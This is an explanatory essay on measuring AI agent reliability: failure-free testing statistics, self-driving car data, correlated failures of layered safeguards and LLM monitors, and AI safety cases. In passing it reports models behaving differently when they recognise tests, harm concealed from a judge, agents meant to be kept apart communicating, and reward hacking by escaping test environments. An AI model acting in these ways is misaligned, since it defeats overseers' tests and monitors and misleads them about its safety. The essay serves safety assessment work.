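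Highly reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone network's switches in the US, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know a system is this reliable until it has had a great deal of use.

Regulators have responded in different ways. Aviation guidance sets no numerical limit for software errors and relies on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed. Under guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection.

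Some engineers think that asking for failure probabilities wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a calculation showing limited grounds for confidence is useful. Others had reported that they proposed a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, which they deny. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect.

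### What a failure-free record predicts

Bayesian statistics gives a direct answer to how long a good record is likely to continue. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. For a convenient family of priors with two adjustable numbers, a and b, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀:

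R(t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

They represent an assessor with no prior knowledge by a = 1 and b = 0, which gives:

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this assessor should put the probability of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%. The probability is 91% for another 100 hours but only 9% for another 10,000. The record is weak evidence because it doesn't rule out a failure rate of about one in 1,000 hours, and at that rate there is a substantial risk of a failure in the next 1,000 hours.

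Other priors that represent ignorance give somewhat different answers. With a = 0.5, the chance that a second period of equal length will be failure-free is 71%. But the chance for a period a million times as long is only 0.1%, so the choice of prior doesn't justify claims of extreme reliability.

A strong prior can support a claim of much higher reliability than the test alone could, but the claim then rests almost entirely on the prior. With a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀, where b is the median the assessor believed in before the test and t₀ is the time tested without a failure. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000, the assessor must already have believed in a median of 999,000 hours.

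Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior knowledge without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states only the part they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for the rest. For example, the assessor might give a probability θ that the software has no relevant faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate above zero.

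The worst case puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on whichever single failure rate makes the forecast least favourable. If r = (1 − θ)/θ, the chance that a failure-free period will be followed by another of equal length is at least:

2 × (√(1 + r) − 1)/r

Suppose a system has run for some period without failing, and θ is the probability, judged before that period, that it cannot fail at all. The probability that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is then at least 83% if θ is 50%, and at least 97% if θ is 90%. An assessor who knew nothing about the system beforehand would put this probability at 50%. For a future period ten times as long, the minimums are 60% and 93%, compared with 9% for that assessor.

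A claim of perfection is hard to defend for a language model, which samples its outputs at random. An assessor can more realistically start with a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. The assessor wants to show that the rate is at most P, which is higher than ε. The prior least favourable to this claim puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining probability just above P. Under that prior, n failure-free trials multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about e^(n × (P − ε)). The next table uses a P of 1 in a million and an ε of 1 in 10 million.

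| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in at most 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |

Even 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times lower than the target shortens the test by less than a factor of four compared with the one the rule of three requires. If the prior belief is about the target rate itself (ε = P), testing adds no confidence in the worst case, because the prior can place its two failure rates on either side of the target, too close together for any test to distinguish. An assessor who overestimates θ will also still be overconfident after the test, because the method takes the stated belief as given.

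### The evidence from self-driving cars

Driving suits these methods because crashes are rare per mile and human drivers provide a well-measured benchmark. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

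Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive. Injury rates take much less driving to test. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate.

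When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
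|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The published figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human benchmark is exact and crashes are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

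Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. At the national rate, the average over 271 million miles would be about three deaths, so even a record with none would fall just short of 95% confidence. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles.

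The comparison has other limits. Waymo did the analysis itself, although it used public crash reports and methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals. The analysis covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities with little snow. Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

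A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (Carrier Management, 2026). With 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. The reported reduction in injury crashes was 81% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal data.

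All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same, as Strigini notes in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's total combines many software and hardware releases. The company says that splitting it would weaken the statistics, and it uses a separate safety assessment to approve each new release. If the current release had driven 20 million miles without a death, those miles alone would rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

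The evidence shows that greater autonomy can go together with a lower failure rate. The human drivers whom Waymo's software replaced could be drunk, tired or distracted. But the studies compare the software with human drivers, not with the same software under a human supervisor, so they don't show that removing supervision made the software safer. Waymo also chose where to operate without drivers, and its cars can still ask remote staff for help in unusual situations.

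### What changes for AI agents

Many AI agents are much easier to test in bulk than aircraft or cars. If a run takes half an hour, 10,000 copies can complete 3 million runs in just over six days, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take 17 years.

Butler and Finelli recognised that slow systems, which receive inputs less often, could take much less time to test. They calculated the expected time to find a failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, if each test takes a tenth of a second. The time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that receives an input once a day, and 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing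 it.

When tests are easy to run in large numbers, doubts about their quality matter more than how many are run. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that confidence from simulated testing then depends on whether the test software and the method of judging results are trustworthy. The next table shows how several faults in the tests would weaken the bound from 3 million failure-free runs, assuming the worst case for each fault.

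| Fault in the tests | Upper bound on the failure rate in use | Would more of the same tests help? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | Yes |
| The judge detects only half of failures | 1 in 500,000 | Yes |
| One kind of task makes up 1% of use but 0.1% of tests | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, but adding that kind of task is more efficient |
| The model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves differently in them | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, if the other 10% resemble real use |
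| The tests repeat 3,000 situations 1,000 times each | 1 in 1,000 | No, they need new situations |
| The tests omit a kind of task that makes up 1% of use | 1 in 100 | No |

The bound for the judge assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind, such as harm that an agent has concealed, extra runs provide no more evidence about how rare that kind is.

Differences between testing and use affect ordinary software too. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Developers of an agent can sample tasks from real use and adjust the mix, but they can't sample tasks that users will invent after release. They also can't run 3 million tests in real systems where a mistake could be irreversible, so tests of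 the most severe failures usually need a simulation.

Clustering of failures is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the number of runs. Schwarzer and Niekum cite studies in which testers attacked models and found that the failures fell into several groups. Because failures recur in the same situations, extra computing power is better used to test a wider variety of situations than to repeat the same ones, unless the aim is to measure a known risk.

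Testers can check a known risk in far fewer runs by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose the situation arises in 1 run out of 1,000, and the developer wants it to cause failures in fewer than 1 run in a million. The agent must then fail less than once in every 1,000 times the situation occurs. Showing this takes 3,000 failure-free tests instead of 3 million. Waymo did something similar by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This approach requires a good estimate of how often the situation arises, and it can't test situations that nobody has thought of.

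Tests that a model recognises are the hardest to fix. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of them, so adding more would improve its record without providing more evidence about how it behaves in real use. Recognition can also make failures look more common than they are. The models that did harm in Anthropic's simulations thought their surroundings weren't real, and they might have been more careful in real use. Developers can build tests from real tasks to make them harder to recognise, but they then need evidence that the model can't tell the tests from real use.

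A new model raises another problem, because the old record describes a different system. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount. A developer's past success offers only modest reassurance. If an assessor starts with no opinion of the developer's methods and ten earlier models have all met the target, their formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%. They think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

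Developers can partly solve this problem by running automated tests on each new model, but the tests must be new. If a developer fixes every failure that a set of tests reveals and then runs the same set again, a perfect score is only weak evidence of a low failure rate on other tasks.

Choosing between versions by their test results causes a similar error. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, each of which fails once in a million runs, and gives each one 3 million new tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing every test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The developer could release that version with an apparently sound 95% bound on its failure rate, even though it is no safer than the other 19. To get a valid bound, the developer could run the chosen version on a further set of tests that played no part in the choice, and calculate the bound from those results alone.

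Real use eventually produces far more runs than any test, under real conditions and in situations nobody planned. A developer can release a model to a few users first and expand as failure-free runs accumulate. This record is informative only if someone would notice the failures, and whether anyone would is also the main uncertainty in the 2026 transcript reviews. Users bear the risk, so this approach suits failures that people can detect quickly and undo. Evidence about failures that would be catastrophic the first time has to come from other sources.

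## Layered safeguards and failures with a shared cause

Engineers often need a failure rate far too low to confirm by testing the whole system, but they can still test its parts. If harm occurs only when several safeguards fail at once, engineers can multiply the safeguards' individual failure rates to get a very low combined rate. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is much harder to test than the individual rates.

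### Fault trees and defence in depth

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards between a failure and the harm it could do, so that none has to be perfect. For an AI agent, these safeguards might be a permission check, an automatic monitor and a person who approves risky actions.

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst starts with an undesired event and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. If the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the probabilities roughly add, as long as they are small.

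Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's customer database. The deletion goes ahead only if the permission check, the monitor and the reviewer all miss it, so an AND gate joins the three misses. If each layer independently misses 1% of such attempts, one in a million gets through.

But all three layers might rely on the same inventory record, which wrongly lists the database as a disposable test copy. The permission check would then allow the deletion, the monitor would ignore it and the reviewer would approve it. Analysts look for such routes to failure by listing the minimal cut sets, which PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview* defines as the smallest sets of events that together cause the undesired event. In this example, one minimal cut set contains three separate faults, and the other contains only the wrong record.

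### The beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared weakness makes several safeguards fail together. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to estimate its effect. In this model, each layer misses a fraction Q of failures, and a fraction β of those misses comes from a cause that all the layers share. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs.

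The shared cause defeats all the layers with probability βQ. Otherwise, each layer must fail for its own reasons, which happens with probability (1 − β)Q per layer. For n layers, the chance that a failure gets through is approximately:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n

With three layers, Q = 1% and β = 10%, the probability that all three fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, or 0.0010007. About one failure in 1,000 gets through, a thousand times as many as if the layers failed independently.

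| Layers, each missing 1% | Independent (β = 0) | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With β = 10%, a third layer adds little and a fourth adds almost nothing. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal this, because each still misses only 1% of failures. But the second layer misses 11% of the failures that get past the first, and the third misses 93% of those that get past the first two.

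When added to an existing layer, a weak layer that fails for different reasons can stop more failures than a strong one that resembles the first. Suppose the first layer misses 1% of failures. If a similar second layer misses half of those, 0.5% of all failures get past both. If a different kind of layer misses 10% of failures, regardless of whether the first layer caught them, only 0.1% get past both.

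The model is crude because a real cause may affect only two of the three layers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that uncertainty in modelling common causes can lead analysts to overestimate them. But layers can also fail together without sharing any fault. Suppose 2% of failures are so hard to detect that each layer independently misses half of them, and every layer catches all the rest. Each layer still misses 1% of failures overall, but one failure in 400 gets past all three.

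Showing that layers are independent takes about as much testing as measuring the final failure rate directly. By the rule of three, testers would have to introduce 3 million failures, and the layers would have to stop all of them, to show that no more than one in a million gets through. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

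### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether they did.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference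 program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that the expected number was about 127 if the failures were independent. Under the same assumption, the published failure rates imply that three or more programs should have failed together less than once on average, but they did so 704 times.

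About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two arrangements. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, not the specification. They later found that some programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated but affected the same difficult inputs.

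Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was small and the development process too casual. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that a UCLA experiment had found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and that only one pair of these was identical.

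In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested independence, and argued that its 64-page specification had dictated much of the design and so reduced diversity. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led experiment in which 20 programs from four universities failed to show independence. One of their critics, John Kelly, had worked on that experiment.

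The reply also shows that voting was useful. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a group of three failed on 0.004%, a rate about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.0001%, roughly 40 times lower again. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations assuming independence could be far too optimistic, not that voting was worthless.

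In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, regardless of which agent wrote them or in which language.

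Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times on its own, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times, so shared mistakes removed most of the potential benefit.

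### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

An analyst can add a common cause to a fault tree only if someone has thought of it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, such as nuclear power plants, nobody can foresee all the important combinations of faults. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly triggers the next, with little slack or opportunity to intervene. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are unavoidable. He called them normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

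On this view, extra safeguards can cause accidents as well as prevent them, because each one adds parts and interactions. They also add false alarms. If three independent layers each block 1% of legitimate actions, together they block about 3%, and staff may be tempted to bypass them.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control, for instance, ran hazardous, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, a willingness to report mistakes, and authority for junior staff to act on danger, such as the power of even a low-ranking sailor to stop a landing on a carrier.

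Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. This looked like a hard case for Perrow, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war. Sagan searched the archives for near misses and found many, along with a tendency to hide them or draw the wrong lessons from them.

In one case, a safeguard itself created a risk of a false alarm. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed a few miles from the early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland. It had been circling the area so that its crew could report whether the base had come under attack. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the result could have looked like an attack.

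Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow and that the good record owed something to luck. However, none of the near misses became a disaster, so a defender of the Berkeley view could count each one as a success for the safeguards. A list of near misses isn't enough to decide between the two views without an estimate of how likely each one was to become a disaster.

AI agents can have both of Perrow's properties, tight coupling and complex interactions. They act within seconds, and in 2026 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate. The aircraft carrier crews that the Berkeley researchers studied repeat similar operations for years, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Developers can loosen the coupling by delaying irreversible actions or limiting how many an agent can take before someone checks the results.

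### Correlated errors between language models

Developers often use one language model to check another. If both are copies of the same model, they share its faults, and the checker may accept the same bad argument. Using a different model as the checker should help, but recent measurements show that different models also make many of the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they do so individually with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint probability is:

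p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When errors are rare, the term containing the correlation ρ dominates, and ρ plays nearly the same role as β. If two checkers each miss 1% of failures and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, about 0.27% of failures get past both, roughly 27 times the rate for independent checkers.

That correlation comes from the study's comparison of 15 models. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. Individual errors were common in these tests, so accuracy mattered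 as much as correlation. Diversity should matter more when errors are rare, if the correlation stays the same.

Adding more models also has limited value. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. With r = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many of the items.

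If any one checker can block an action, a failure gets through only when all of them miss it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) shows that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often this happens. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), but a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The sample is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

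It is less clear whether the problem grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that programs written by stronger models had failures less similar to those of other models' programs. However, the first study looked at matching wrong answers, while the second looked at programs failing the same tests.

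Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, at 3.4 standard deviations above chance compared with 2.0 on ordinary inputs. However, they ran about twice as many tests on unusual inputs. That alone would raise 2.0 to about 3.0, so most of the difference may come from the number of tests.

These studies mostly used questions and programming problems with fairly high error rates, so they don't give a value of β for monitors that watch for rare, harmful actions. But they show that a developer can't assume two models fail independently just because they come from different companies.

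### What makes safeguards more independent

Safeguards are more likely to fail separately if they use different methods and different information. In retrospective tests, Anthropic found that one model-based monitor would have missed one of the company's 2026 incidents, but that other safeguards would have blocked it. Using different methods doesn't guarantee that failures will be independent, though. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, probes made fewer mistakes than the models' written answers, but the probes' mistakes were at least as correlated between models.

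Permissions enforced outside the model fail for different reasons than a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. If an agent doesn't have the password to a database, no argument it produces can make the database accept a deletion. The control can still fail if someone configures it wrongly or the agent finds a flaw in the software. Anthropic acknowledged that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to keep its model access keys outside the test environment, check that the environment is isolated before each test, and monitor runs as they happen.

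Physical limits depend even less on the model's behaviour. An agent can't erase a backup disk disconnected from the network, and a motor can't exceed the force its hardware can produce. Such limits often make failures less severe without making them less frequent, so they remain useful when all detection has failed.

A human check adds a different kind of judgement, but only if the reviewer has independent information and enough time. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will probably miss whatever the summary leaves out. Reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had done so for some of the flawed training environments that its automatic monitors had flagged.

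Developers can measure part of the remaining dependence by giving each layer the cases that earlier layers missed. If a second layer catches all 30 of 30 such cases, developers can be 95% confident that its miss rate on cases of this kind is below about 10%. If the first layer misses 1% of failures, developers need to produce about 3,000 failures deliberately to collect those 30 cases, and the failures they produce must resemble those in real use.

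## Safety cases and confidence in their conclusions

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system has to combine test results, estimates of how safeguards fail, and judgements about how people will use the system. A safety case combines these in a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Its readers need to know how much risk remains if the argument is correct, and how likely the argument is to be wrong.

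### Origins and parts

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Offshore oil and gas followed after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulations in 1992 required a safety case for every offshore installation, and regulations in 1994 extended the idea to railways. These rules leave the choice of safety measures largely to the operator, who must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

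A safety case has these main parts:

- top claim: what the case as a whole is meant to show, for a stated system and use
- sub-claims: narrower statements that together imply the top claim
- evidence: test results, records and analyses that support the sub-claims
- assumptions: conditions that the argument relies on but does not prove
- recorded doubts: known reasons why part of the argument might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters

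Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram so that a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. They start the case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of use.

### A case for an agent that changes live software

Suppose an AI agent makes 100,000 changes a year to a company's production software, the live programs its customers use. The company mainly fears destructive changes, which delete or corrupt customer data. The top claim in its safety case is that the agent has at most a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of customer data in the next year.

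| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10,000 of the agent's changes is destructive | 30,000 realistic test changes, none of them destructive |
| Automatic checks miss at most 1 in 100 destructive changes | 300 destructive changes made on purpose, all caught |
| Staff fail to restore the data after at most 1 in 10 of the changes that get through | 30 recovery drills, all successful |

Each limit is a 95% upper bound from the rule of three. Multiplying the limits by the number of changes gives the expected number of permanent losses in a year:

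100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.01

The chance of at least one loss is therefore at most about 1%. The 1 in 10,000 in this calculation is the agent's own failure probability. If the company had extrapolated that figure from its worst test results, it would also have to record the assumption that the tests included the rare kinds of failure that Schwarzer and Niekum warn can be missing.

The case also assumes that the test changes resemble real ones, that the model and its permissions stay the same, and that the agent can't alter the backups. One doubt is that a change might corrupt data slowly, so that the checks pass it and the backups copy the damage before anyone notices. If every change that gets past the checks is of this kind, recovery always fails and the expected number of losses rises tenfold to 0.1 a year, even though all the test results in the table could be the same. The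 company could address this doubt by running recovery drills with slow corruption, or by keeping old backups longer.

### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in earnest in 2024. That year Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- inability: the system isn't capable of causing the harm
- control: the system may be capable of it, but safeguards would prevent it
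- trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm, but people can rely on it not to
- deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe

The safety case for the software agent cannot use an inability argument, because the agent can delete data. It combines a control argument, based on the checks and backups, with a modest trustworthiness argument, based on how rarely the agent makes destructive changes. Greater autonomy usually shifts safety cases towards control and trustworthiness arguments, because each new permission lets the system do something it could not do before.

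Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Also in 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues described a safety case more broadly, as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers have since published a sketch of a safety case based on AI control and a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

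Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" more than the method behind it. Most AI safety cases, they object, cover only the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Their own example for AI covers the choice of training data, later training, release and monitoring.

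Reward hacking partly supports this criticism. If training rewarded a model for breaking out of its test environment, evaluators may learn more about the danger from the training record than from a short test of the finished model.

### How doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. They give the analogy of a forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose past predictions of sunshine were right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, which is separate from what the forecast predicts.

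They applied this to a small part of AISI's cyberattack template, the claim that a developer would take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and shut the model down within one. Counting the justifications that link the evidence to these claims, this part of the argument has seven components, and all seven must hold. If p₁ to p₇ are the levels of confidence in them, there are two simple ways to combine them:

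Product: p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

Multiplying the confidence in each component gives the correct overall confidence if the components are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a lower limit on overall confidence whether or not they are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe this method as assuming independence too.

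| Confidence in each component | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

To be 95% confident in this fragment, a developer would therefore need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be very difficult, and a complete safety case has many more components. In the software example, if each of the three limits is 95% certain, we can be at least 85% confident that all of them hold, before accounting for doubt about the assumptions.

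Both formulas penalise thoroughness. Replacing one vague step with five careful ones adds four places for doubt, even if they improve the argument. Confidence can rise when separate lines of evidence support the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, there is a 1% chance that both are. A shared assumption removes much of this benefit, as a shared weakness does for layered safeguards.

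Barrett and colleagues suggest asking a panel of language models to estimate each probability in a safety case. This adapts the Delphi method, which normally collects and refines the judgements of human experts. Other people could then repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But language models often make the same mistakes as one another, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

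### When doubt outweighs the calculated risk

A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. One of their examples was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. The theory, the model or the arithmetic in such an argument may be wrong, so the total risk has two parts:

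Total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose an argument concludes that the risk is one in a million (10^-6), but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand (10^-3). The total is:

0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

This is eleven times the stated figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The next table varies the calculated risk but keeps the chance of a flaw, and the risk if there is one, the same.

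| Calculated risk | Total risk | Total ÷ calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,200 | 1.1 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 91,000 | 11 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

Lowering the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the total risk by only about a tenth, while halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it far more. The one-in-a-million figure would account for at least half of the total only if the chance of a flaw were below about 0.1%.

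The effect is smaller for modest claims. If the annual risk of losing data is 1% when the software agent's safety case is right and 5% when it is wrong, a 15% chance that the case is wrong raises the total risk from 1% to 1.6%.

Under the formula, a developer who claims a one-in-a-million risk must also defend an estimate of what the risk would be if the argument failed. A critic who proposes an alarming value for that estimate needs to support it too, for example with the accident record of similar systems. The formula doesn't justify assuming the worst, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

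### What Anthropic's risk reports state

Anthropic has published a series of reports that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might take misaligned actions that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to the summary of a talk by the report's lead author, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The team found the usual division into capability, alignment and control arguments inadequate for current models.

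Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four risks and rates each of them in words.

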